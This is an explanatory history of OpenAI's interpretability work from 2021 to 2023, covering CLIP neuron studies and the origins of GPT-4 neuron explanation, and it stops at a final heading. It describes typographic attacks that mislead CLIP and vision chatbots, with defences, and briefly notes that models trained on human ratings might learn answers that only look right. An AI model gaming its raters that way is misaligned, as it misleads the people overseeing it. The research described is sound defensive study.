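# OpenAI's interpretability research after Chris Olah's departure, 2021 to 2023

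## The interpretability team at OpenAI and Chris Olah's departure

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Chris Olah led this research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left to co-found a rival company, Anthropic. Some of his colleagues stayed, and in March 2021 OpenAI published a study of the neurons in CLIP, its model that matches images with captions. The work then dwindled until May 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Throughout this period, the research involved finding out what a single neuron responds to and judging whether the answer was right. In 2020 people did this by hand, mostly on networks that classify photographs.

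### What a neuron responds to

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation. Olah's team took most of its examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before it and replaces any negative result with zero:

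activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Here the a's are the activations of earlier neurons and the w's are weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. The network repeats the same calculation at many positions across the image, so one neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each patch.

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which are named only by their position. For example, 4e:55 is unit 55 in a layer called mixed4e. Nobody designed 4e:55 for a purpose, and its weights aren't labeled. To find out what makes it fire, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most, which are called the neuron's dataset examples. These examples can't separate features that always appear together. If every photograph that activates a neuron contains both a dog's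 eyes and a dog's fur, the researcher can't tell from the photographs alone which of the two matters.

Feature visualization gets around this by making a picture from scratch. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image provides evidence about causes that a photograph can't. Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but doesn't resemble anything real. The usual remedies are to penalize fine-grained patterns and to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only shapes that still activate the neuron after these changes build up.

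The method has another weakness, which matters more for a neuron like 4e:55. An optimized image tends to show only one of the things that a neuron fires for. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes a way to generate several images at once and push them apart. For each image the computer builds a table, G, of how strongly each pair of neurons in a layer fires together across the picture. It then maximizes the chosen neuron's activation together with a diversity term:

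diversity = − Σ (over all pairs of different images a, b) cosine similarity of Gₐ and G_b

The more alike two images are by this measure, the larger the penalty. In one trial, the single optimized image for a neuron contained eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might have concluded that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images with no eyes and one with upward-curving edges, so dog fur became the better guess. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, including a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

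For neuron 4e:55, the varied images from 2017 showed cats, foxes and cars. A neuron that fires for several unrelated things like this is polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed cat faces, cat legs and car fronts for the same neuron. It rejected the idea that the neuron responds to a hidden common property, such as a sheen or a rounded outline, because the visualizations contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, each quite distinct. The 2020 list omits foxes. The discrepancy is small, but these descriptions came from people looking at pictures, and neither article gave a score to show which list fitted the neuron better.

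### The Clarity team and the Circuits project

Olah's group at OpenAI was called the Clarity team. *Zoom In* had six authors and appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded. In 2018, Olah had begun trying to work out what neurons do from their weights. Gabriel Goh built on this work and found the first recurring pattern in the weights. Nick Cammarata extended it to larger groups of neurons and made the most thorough study of any one family, the curve detectors. Ludwig Schubert analysed neurons that fire at the border between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. He also built the software used for the research with Cammarata, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter.

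In their Circuits project, Olah and colleagues tried to explain a vision model by examining its neurons and the connections between them. They used "circuit" to mean a group of neurons and the weights that link them. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, usually single neurons but sometimes combinations of them; the weights between features form understandable circuits; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

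One example is a car detector in the layer mixed4c. It takes input from one neuron that fires for wheels and another that fires for car windows, and its weights favour wheels in the lower part of its patch and windows in the upper part. Anyone who knows what the two earlier neurons respond to can read this arrangement from the weights. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network handle more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n fully independent directions, but for exponentially many that are almost independent. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can usually tell the two signals apart.

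On this account, polysemantic neurons like 4e:55 arise because the network economizes on neurons. The car circuit is decent evidence for this, because the network had a clean car detector and then mixed its signal with others. Polysemantic neurons still make it harder to explain a network neuron by neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The team hoped to "unfold" such neurons into clean ones, or to train networks without them, but in 2020 it could do neither.

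How would anyone know that a description of a neuron was correct? The team's most careful answer concerned the curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that fire for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence:

- Feature visualization for these neurons reliably produces curves.
- The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle, while photographs that excite them moderately contain less perfect curves or slightly wrong angles.
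- Computer-drawn curves make them fire near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not make them fire strongly.
- As a researcher rotates a photograph, one detector gradually falls silent and the detector for the next angle starts up.
- The weights leading into the neurons amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
- The later neurons that draw on them respond to circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
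- When the team set weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

The team acknowledged that even this demanding standard, which establishes that curves make the neurons fire, does not rule out something else that makes them fire rarely or weakly. Meeting the standard also takes a lot of work. The team wrote of "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons, and some of the tests get harder for more abstract subjects. Synthetic pictures of a dog's head require a 3D model of a dog, while a curve takes a line of code. The team expected the tests based on weights to hold up better for such subjects.

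Many researchers doubted the approach. Some thought that apparently meaningful neurons were mistakes, or that image classifiers relied mainly on texture. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal because they had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks but had not compared whole circuits. In an online discussion of *Zoom In* among people interested in AI safety, one commenter worried that researchers would get very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important, such as deception, in the remaining 5%. Another suggested rebuilding the network from the part that people understand and measuring how much worse it performs, with a large drop counting against the method.

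That proposal addresses how much of a network the explanations cover, which the curve-detector evidence can't show. The researchers were far from being able to carry it out on a large network. By 2021, the largest circuit they had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

### OpenAI Microscope

The team helped maintain Lucid, a free software library for feature visualization, but readers who wanted to check a claim about a neuron still had to run the software themselves, and doing so for a whole network could take hundreds of GPU hours. In April 2020 OpenAI put ready-made visualizations on a public website, OpenAI Microscope. Its main contributors were Schubert, Petrov and Carter.

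The site opened with eight or nine vision models; OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement gives both numbers. They included InceptionV1 and AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The collection held millions of images, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. A visitor saw each model as a diagram of connected layers and chose a "location" to examine and a "technique" for picturing it, in InfoQ's (2020) terms. The techniques included feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of how strongly a neuron responded to families of computer-drawn images.

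Microscope's most useful feature may have been the ability to link to any neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a car detector. If a researcher claimed that neuron 4c:447 detects cars using a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, they could link to all three. A reader at another institution could then look at the neurons within seconds and disagree if the pictures didn't support the claim. The links also showed which network the claim was about, which had been a source of confusion because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. The team said this quick access helped it discover unexpected features. But readers still had to interpret the pictures themselves, and Microscope's models had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total.

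In March 2021 OpenAI added CLIP RN50x4, one of the larger versions of CLIP, to Microscope, with feature visualizations and dataset examples for every neuron. Because CLIP had learned from captions as well as pictures, the new pages also had text visualizations, which describe in words what a neuron responds to. Goh and Petrov had to move Microscope to different underlying software to make this work.

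Lucid, the original image-making code, is no longer under development. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists it as archived, with its last change in February 2023. Microscope would not need Lucid to display existing images, but it remains unclear whether the site is still online or whether anyone at OpenAI maintains it.

### The departures to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning the project that became Anthropic. They had told OpenAI that it would probably focus less on product development and more on research.

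The announcement did not name the colleagues. Olah and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, announced on Twitter that they were also leaving. Participants in an online thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, identified others over the following weeks, including Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and the researchers Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Nicholas Joseph, Amanda Askell and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen the safety and policy teams, left between December and February. All of them went to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, left at about the same time to work independently.

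The public statements from that month are cordial but include little about the reasons for the departures. Dario Amodei told his coworkers that they all shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to a collaborative relationship. The founders have said more about the research itself. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that he and Olah made interpretability a central part of the new company and shifted the research from vision models to language models. They soon found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. Mixed neurons like 4e:55 had been an awkward case in InceptionV1, but they were the norm in language models.

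Only part of the interpretability team left OpenAI, and several members stayed. Goh and Cammarata were still there in May 2023 and co-wrote *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). The team's old name was also still in use after Olah left. When the CLIP study came out in March 2021, Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) presented it as work from OpenAI's "CLARITY project". Goh led the study and Olah was a co-author. The contribution notes in Goh, Olah and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credit Olah with mentoring every member of the team through it.

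## How researchers worked out what neurons in CLIP respond to

Goh and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons* on 4 March 2021, about two months after Olah left OpenAI. The paper's contribution notes credit both Olah and researchers who stayed. Goh, the research lead, found the first multimodal neurons, which fire for one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or written words, and he did much of the engineering needed to study them. Olah mentored the team, wrote the section on neurons for geographic regions, and developed an image-making technique that Goh extended. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand, and Chelsea Voss tested whether written words could fool the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

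Cammarata also suggested the comparison with the brain that frames the paper. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported single neurons in the human brain that each fired for one person. The best known fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. CLIP has a neuron that fires for people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". A face detector in the older InceptionV1, by contrast, fires for photographed faces but hardly at all for drawings or text.

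In *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht calls the comparison between CLIP and the brain "a little bit weird". The brain findings are disputed, and Gabriel Kreiman, one of the scientists behind them, now doubts them. CLIP is also trained to match pictures with captions, which is an obvious reason for it to develop abstract features. The findings about CLIP rest on tests of CLIP alone, so none of this affects them.

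### CLIP's two sides

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training procedure, which takes a batch of N images with their N captions and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lower it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs collected from the internet. For each image, it had to pick the right caption out of 32,768, according to Kahn's *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (2021).

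Once trained, CLIP can classify a new image by comparing it with a caption written for each category and picking the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

Goh's team studied neurons on CLIP's vision side, which never receives the caption, so a neuron there that fires for a word is responding to the shapes of letters in the picture. The team found multimodal neurons in every version of CLIP it examined, but concentrated on the last convolutional layer of the vision side in the mid-sized RN50x4. That layer has about 2,560 neurons.

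### Finding out what one neuron fires for

The researchers usually began with dataset examples. Michael Petrov wrote the software to collect them on a large scale, and he and Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron while looking through the results.

Feature visualization was harder to use than it had been on InceptionV1. A CLIP neuron may fire for a face, a logo, a landscape and a word, and the 2017 method of generating varied images doesn't let the researcher choose which of these appear. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme. The researcher collects pictures of, say, faces, and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell them from ordinary pictures using the activations in an early layer of CLIP. The computer then looks for the image x that maximizes

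f(g(x)) + w·(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the early layer, and f is the rest of the calculation up to the chosen neuron. The first term, f(g(x)), is the neuron's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, ∇f(g(x)) lists how much the neuron's activation would change if each early activation rose slightly. Multiplying this list by g(x) entry by entry, written ⊙, estimates how much each early activation contributes to the neuron. The weights w come from the linear probe and are high for activations typical of faces, so the second term is large when the neuron is firing because of face-like content.

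A simpler second term, w·g(x), would reward any face-like content, even content that doesn't affect the neuron. Goh and colleagues tried it and got much worse pictures. With the full version and the face theme, the pictures for emotion neurons showed smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock. But researchers have to choose the theme first, so they can still miss a facet that nobody has thought of.

The third probe was new to this kind of work, since few earlier vision models could read. The team made pictures of English words, ran them through CLIP and listed the words that made each neuron fire most. A neuron for the colour yellow fired for "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Word lists are quick to check, so the team also used them to estimate how many neurons respond to places. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, all five top words were explicitly geographic. But this count leaves out a Canada neuron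 that fires for "hockey". After allowing for such cases, the team estimated about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition. The team could also check some of these neurons with an unlabelled world map, where the neurons fired for the right region.

### Testing a description across the whole range of activation

These methods all look at what makes a neuron fire most strongly, which happens rarely. To study the rest of a neuron's behaviour, Cammarata divided the range from its lowest to its highest activation into equal steps and collected a fixed number of images for each. Finding enough images for the extreme steps required running millions of them through the model. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron, so that their theories about the neuron couldn't influence the labels. The team used activations from before the network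 replaces negative values with zero, and measured them in standard deviations.

The team's most thorough analysis was of a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Cammarata's method yielded about 650 labelled images. Of those with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. At lower activations, the neuron responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

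Rappers, the video game Fortnite, and images connected with black and gay rights were at the negative end. Only four of the labelled images concerned these rights, too few to rely on, so the team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each before looking at their activations. The activations were reliably about three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., had a stronger effect than general ones.

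These charts show what is usually in the picture when a neuron fires at a given strength. They can't show how often the neuron fails to fire when its subject is present, because nearly all images produce activations close to zero and the misses are lost among them. The team therefore searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. This test starts with the subject and measures the activation, though its results depend on which photographs the image search returns.

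A second neuron shows why researchers needed to look at medium-strength activations as well as the strongest ones. It fired most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols of African countries, but at medium strength, which is far more common, it fired mostly for people of African descent. A researcher who looked only at the top examples would have taken it for a detector of national symbols. The team had not seen such a sharp change in any other neuron it had studied closely. The neuron's name is uncertain, because the paper introduces it as the East Africa neuron but the word it fires for most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. The researchers admitted that they lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the model's three Africa neurons apart properly.

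### How many neurons had an explanation

To estimate roughly how many neurons were interpretable, the team sampled 50 from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, though each of the things they fired for made sense, and the team could not explain the remaining 6%. The interval covers only the chance involved in drawing 50 neurons from thousands and does not account for mistakes in the researchers' own judgments. The Africa neuron suggests that a quick look can produce a plausible label that is wrong for most of what a neuron does.

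Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons, unlike InceptionV1's, responded to things that had nothing in common except the spelling of their names. One fired for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It may have started by responding to similar-looking words and then picked up the other images that go with each of them. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" but did not rule out coincidence.

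Other concepts had no neuron of their own. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron and could not break the concept down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suggested that the information might lie in a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activations, or in some more complicated arrangement. CLIP also recognizes most people through a combination of neurons. A complete list of accurate neuron descriptions would therefore still leave out much of what the model has learned.

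### How neurons combine

The team's simplest test of whether the neurons mattered was to build a classifier that sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet using an average of only three neurons per category. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor for a modern classifier, but random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. The classifier has so few weights that a person can read all of them. For instance, a bird neuron counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses.

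Language takes a further step. Ignoring where things are in the picture, the match between an image and a text is roughly

score = (x_img · W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img is the list of neuron activations, x_text is the list from the language side, and W is a table of weights. For any given sentence, W x_text therefore gives a weight for every neuron. Goh's team calculated these weights for phrases such as "i am feeling bored" and kept the few neurons that best separated one emotion from the others. "Bored" came out as relaxed + grumpy, and "intimate" as soft smile + heart − sick.

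These equations are neater than the raw results because the team removed by hand some neurons that responded to fragments of text. The team also tested the top neuron in each equation by feeding CLIP a blank image and artificially raising that neuron's activation. The score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This is stronger evidence than a set of pictures because it shows how the neuron affects the output, but the test didn't cover the other neurons in each equation.

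### Biased associations

Some of the combinations were troubling. The weights for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and those for "confident" included one for overweight people. OpenAI listed individual neurons with similar problems: a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Photo-tagging software had made that last connection in earlier incidents.

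The team checked whether the terrorism neuron was simply polysemantic, with the rest of the network keeping the two subjects apart. They compared whole patterns of activation for pictures of words, after subtracting the average pattern for 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that doesn't contain "terror", so the association runs through the layer as a whole.

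It is less clear how this affects the model's decisions. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for a sensitive subject can be useful. For example, a neuron for hate speech can help the model match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. But Goh also told Kahn, "I think you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model." Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a fairly small number of extra training examples could break the bad associations, but the paper did not test this.

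### Typographic attacks

If a neuron fires for both piggy banks and dollar signs, then writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and it often does. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. A handwritten label on a real object can be enough to change the classification.

Voss measured how often it works on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The team wrote the same text in the same eight places on each photograph and counted a success when the target category became the model's top answer, leaving out images that had received that answer anyway. Before any attack, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time. The best attacks succeeded on up to 97% of images, and the paper gives these figures for four of them:

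| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to text. These attacks therefore tested the neuron descriptions, each of which predicted a mistake that nobody had seen before. The success rates varied widely, which shows that the descriptions predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. An attacker can also manage without the descriptions, since the team found "shark" by trying out short category names.

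Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated word on them, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's own CLIP models did especially badly. RN50, a smaller relative of the model Goh studied, scored 97.8% with the words covered and 36.6% with them visible, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Another model did worse when its training images had been selected using OpenAI's CLIP, so the weakness can also spread through training data. Among chatbots that accept images, GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, while several smaller open models lost around 40 or more.

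Repairs have concentrated on a different part of the network. Many versions of CLIP process images with a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses components called attention heads to move information between them. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues found that a small set of heads in the later layers carries written words into the summary that CLIP uses to classify the image. They confirmed the cause by raising and lowering these heads' attention to the patches, which made attacks more or less effective. Switching off at most about a tenth of all heads raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by up to 22 points and lowered it on clean ones by less than one point. In a CLIP-based model for detecting skin cancer, written labels had cut accuracy by up to 22 points, and the repair recovered up to 19.

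Text-reading heads have since become easier to find. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) locate them without labelled images. Their five CLIP models averaged 81.5% on clean images and between 46% and 58% on four sets of attacked images. Suppressing the text-reading heads raised the scores on attacked images to between 70% and 82% and lowered the clean-image score by one point or less.

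This kind of repair helps chatbots much less. Hufe and colleagues had warned that it might, because such systems often use information from individual patches as well as the summary. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), who developed the label-free method, report trying a related technique on the chatbot models Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. It raised average accuracy under attack by less than two points.

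Another approach is to change the picture rather than the model. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) makes two edited versions of the picture, replacing suspicious text with different irrelevant words in each, and accepts the new answer only if the model gives it for both. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that attacks had caused in four chatbot models and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4.1-mini.

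## What stopped and what continued in 2021 and 2022

By August 2022, about twenty months after Olah left, OpenAI was doing little interpretability research. The evidence is two public statements from the same week, one by an employee and one by the company.

The employee, Jacob Hilton, had led the work on WebGPT, a language model that looks up answers on the web. He wrote to correct what he saw as misconceptions about OpenAI and to confirm the impressions he thought were right. One impression he confirmed was that "most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the Anthropic split". He added that several members of Olah's team still worked at the company, but that most of them had moved to other subjects.

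Hilton wrote in a personal capacity, but Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. Executives have some reason to soften an admission like this and little reason to exaggerate it, so their review makes it more credible. Hilton also listed it among the claims he expected most informed people to accept, and kept his personal opinions in a separate list. He has since become much more critical of OpenAI, and in March 2026 he warned readers that many of his claims no longer held and that the company's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. His warning is a good reason to distrust the parts of his 2022 account that flatter OpenAI, which don't include the admission about interpretability.

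He also estimated that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment (making models do what people intend) and 15 on policy, together around half of the organization. One commenter thought 30 was too high and guessed about ten full-time equivalents, arguing that projects such as WebGPT mainly advanced capabilities. Hilton replied that he had pursued WebGPT to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight (methods that help people judge AI work too hard for them to check unaided). He gave no figure for interpretability, but by either estimate any remaining work on it was a small part of an alignment group of about 30 people or fewer.

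On 24 August 2022, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, its strategy for keeping very capable AI systems aligned with human intentions. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeff Wu. They listed among the plan's limitations that it gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and invited people with the right background to apply for jobs. Their statement agrees with Hilton's, though the two aren't fully independent, since Leike had also commented on Hilton's draft.

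### The last Circuits articles

The old team's work continued to appear for a few months after Olah left. Besides the CLIP study, five articles in the Circuits series came out in Distill between January and April 2021, and Olah co-authored all five.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021), published on 27 January, described the neurons that fire where fine detail meets a smooth area. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) followed three days later, with the full account of how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors and of the team's hand-made copy of them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), published on 4 February, described the team's methods for making weights readable.

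The two April articles moved away from single neurons. In *Branch Specialization*, published on 5 April, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) looked at networks that split a layer into parallel branches, which can't exchange information until they rejoin. They found that neurons with related functions gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 neurons for curves and related shapes were in a branch that held only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were spread at random, the probability of this would be

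(96/480)³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

That branch also processes larger patches of the image than its neighbours, but patch size alone may not explain its curve detectors. The matching branch in the previous layer has the same patch size, but it specializes in telling colour from black and white and contains no curve detectors.

*Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss and colleagues, followed on 8 April 2021. It examined horizontal stripes in the last layer of weights in many vision models, which were so regular that Ludwig Schubert first took them for a bug. Michael Petrov trained a simple network repeatedly, making one change at a time. When he rotated the training photographs by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When he removed the step that averages the last layer's activations over the whole image, the stripes disappeared. The team proposed that averaging discards the positions of things in the image,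 so the network learns to record their rough vertical position beforehand. Petrov then tested both changes in three standard networks and got the same results, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the averaging.

These experiments are well controlled, and they identify a cause more firmly than most descriptions of single neurons do, but they don't help determine what a particular neuron responds to. The team was aware of the change in scale, and *Weight Banding* lists small scale as one of the major limitations of the earlier circuits work.

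The articles are weaker evidence of continuing research than their dates suggest. Much of the research on curve neurons was finished before the team decided to split it into separate papers, the first of which appeared in 2020. *Visualizing Weights* grew out of a document Olah wrote to explain the team's techniques. Olah was also the first to notice branch specialization, and Chelsea Voss based her article on an earlier one of his. The team probably spent much of early 2021 clearing a backlog. According to the series' index page, more articles were to follow, but *Weight Banding*, the ninth, was the last.

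### Goh and Cammarata after the split

Gabriel Goh came closest to succeeding Olah. In March 2021 Axios described him as OpenAI's lead researcher on CLARITY, but it was writing about a paper the team had just finished, so the description doesn't show that a new programme was under way. By May 2023 Goh had only a small part in the work. The contribution notes in the GPT-4 study by Bills and colleagues credit him with a single suggestion, a rule for computing activations that would make fewer neurons fire at once. This fits Hilton's description of people who had stayed at OpenAI and moved to other subjects.

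Nick Cammarata stayed closer to interpretability, or returned to it. He had led *Curve Circuits*. According to the same notes, the 2023 project began with his idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and he showed that a simple version worked. He also helped write the first code, built much of the viewer for browsing neurons, and found some of the earliest interesting ones. The project's leaders, however, were Jeff Wu and William Saunders, who came from the alignment side of the company.

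### How Wu and Saunders came to interpretability

Wu and Saunders had been working on a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI's main alignment technique in 2022. In this technique, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A person may not be able to find every flaw in a large program or a scientific paper, and a model trained on that person's ratings might learn to give answers that look right, whether or not they are.

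OpenAI responded by training models to help people with the judging. It based this on recursive reward modeling, a proposal in which people use AI assistance to evaluate the next, harder task. The 2021 book-summary project, which Wu worked on, was an early example. Someone who hasn't read a novel needs many hours to check a summary of it, but OpenAI's model also summarized the chapters, so the person could check the book summary against those.

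Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021, after working as a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a research organization, according to METR's *William Saunders* page. He was on the team that trained language models to spot mistakes in other models' work. In the 2022 experiment, a model summarized a text in answer to a question and then criticized its own summary. People who could read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average than people without them. To test whether the model could find mistakes unlike its own, OpenAI also asked people to write summaries that looked plausible but were wrong. The criticisms helped with those too.

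This result is relevant to explaining neurons, which involves a similar difficulty. People can't study every neuron in a large language model by hand, as Olah's team had tried to do with InceptionV1, and they can't easily check a long list of explanations. A model that can describe what several pages of text have in common might write the explanations, and a model might also be used to test them.

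The last part of the August 2022 plan makes the same kind of argument, though it doesn't mention neurons. OpenAI wanted AI systems to take over more and more alignment research, with people mainly reviewing the results. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected reviewing this research to be much easier than producing it, and noted that many of its tasks can be expressed in language or code. Explaining a neuron from text examples is one such task. They also warned that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant, a risk that applies equally to a model that grades explanations.

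Saunders says that after the project on critiques, he refined an idea of Cammarata's into a method for having a language model explain features in language models. According to the notes in Bills and colleagues, he also came up with the first way of scoring the explanations. So the question of what a neuron responds to came from Olah's old team, and the method for judging the answer came from Saunders, who had been studying how models can help people find errors. Wu and Leo Gao built the main internal software for the research.

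Saunders was then promoted to lead a team of four, which tried to understand features in context and released a tool called the transformer debugger. He resigned on 15 February 2024. That September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He later joined the technical staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and has since left.

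### Why the work shrank

The departures best explain the timing. Hilton dated the end of most interpretability research to the split, and the 2021 contribution notes show how much the team had depended on Olah for ideas, drafts and mentoring. But several people with years of experience stayed, and some could clearly run a study without him, as Schubert and Petrov did with weight banding.

The alignment team also lost its head, Paul Christiano, but OpenAI hired Leike, who took over, and the team went on to produce the work on books and critiques. It had seven members at the end of 2020, when it was called the Reflection team. By August 2022, four of them were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. In interpretability, OpenAI was still advertising for researchers that month. Losing a leader can therefore explain an interruption in the interpretability work, but not such a long one.

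OpenAI may have deliberately chosen to focus on human feedback, which would help explain why nobody rebuilt the team sooner. The 2022 plan centred on human feedback and described existing ideas as probably enough to build a system that could speed up alignment research. The approach had also produced results. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The extra training had used less than 2% of the computing power spent on GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Interpretability offered nothing comparable to a company that sold access to its models. Still, "underinvested" is an odd word for a division of effort that the company was happy with. The plan also dates from long after the team broke up, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities in 2022 than of a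 decision in early 2021 to drop the subject.

Hilton's view of OpenAI suggests that individual choices also mattered. He thought that leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions to the researchers, and that they would have welcomed talented people who wanted to start new alignment projects. This was his personal opinion, and he was less confident in it than in his statement about interpretability. It fits how the 2023 project began, with an idea from Cammarata that others took up.

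The researchers also had their own reasons to look elsewhere. In *Weight Banding*, the last article in the series, Petrov, Voss and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether understanding networks had yet led to any significant success in designing better ones. If it had, they thought, more researchers would have paid attention to interpretability and combined it with their own work. This may be the closest thing to an explanation from the people who stayed, none of whom has given a fuller one in public. Former employees have not always been free to speak either. Saunders signed a letter, which he attached to his testimony, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff at AI companies from voicing their concerns.

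## How GPT-4 was used to explain neurons and grade the explanations

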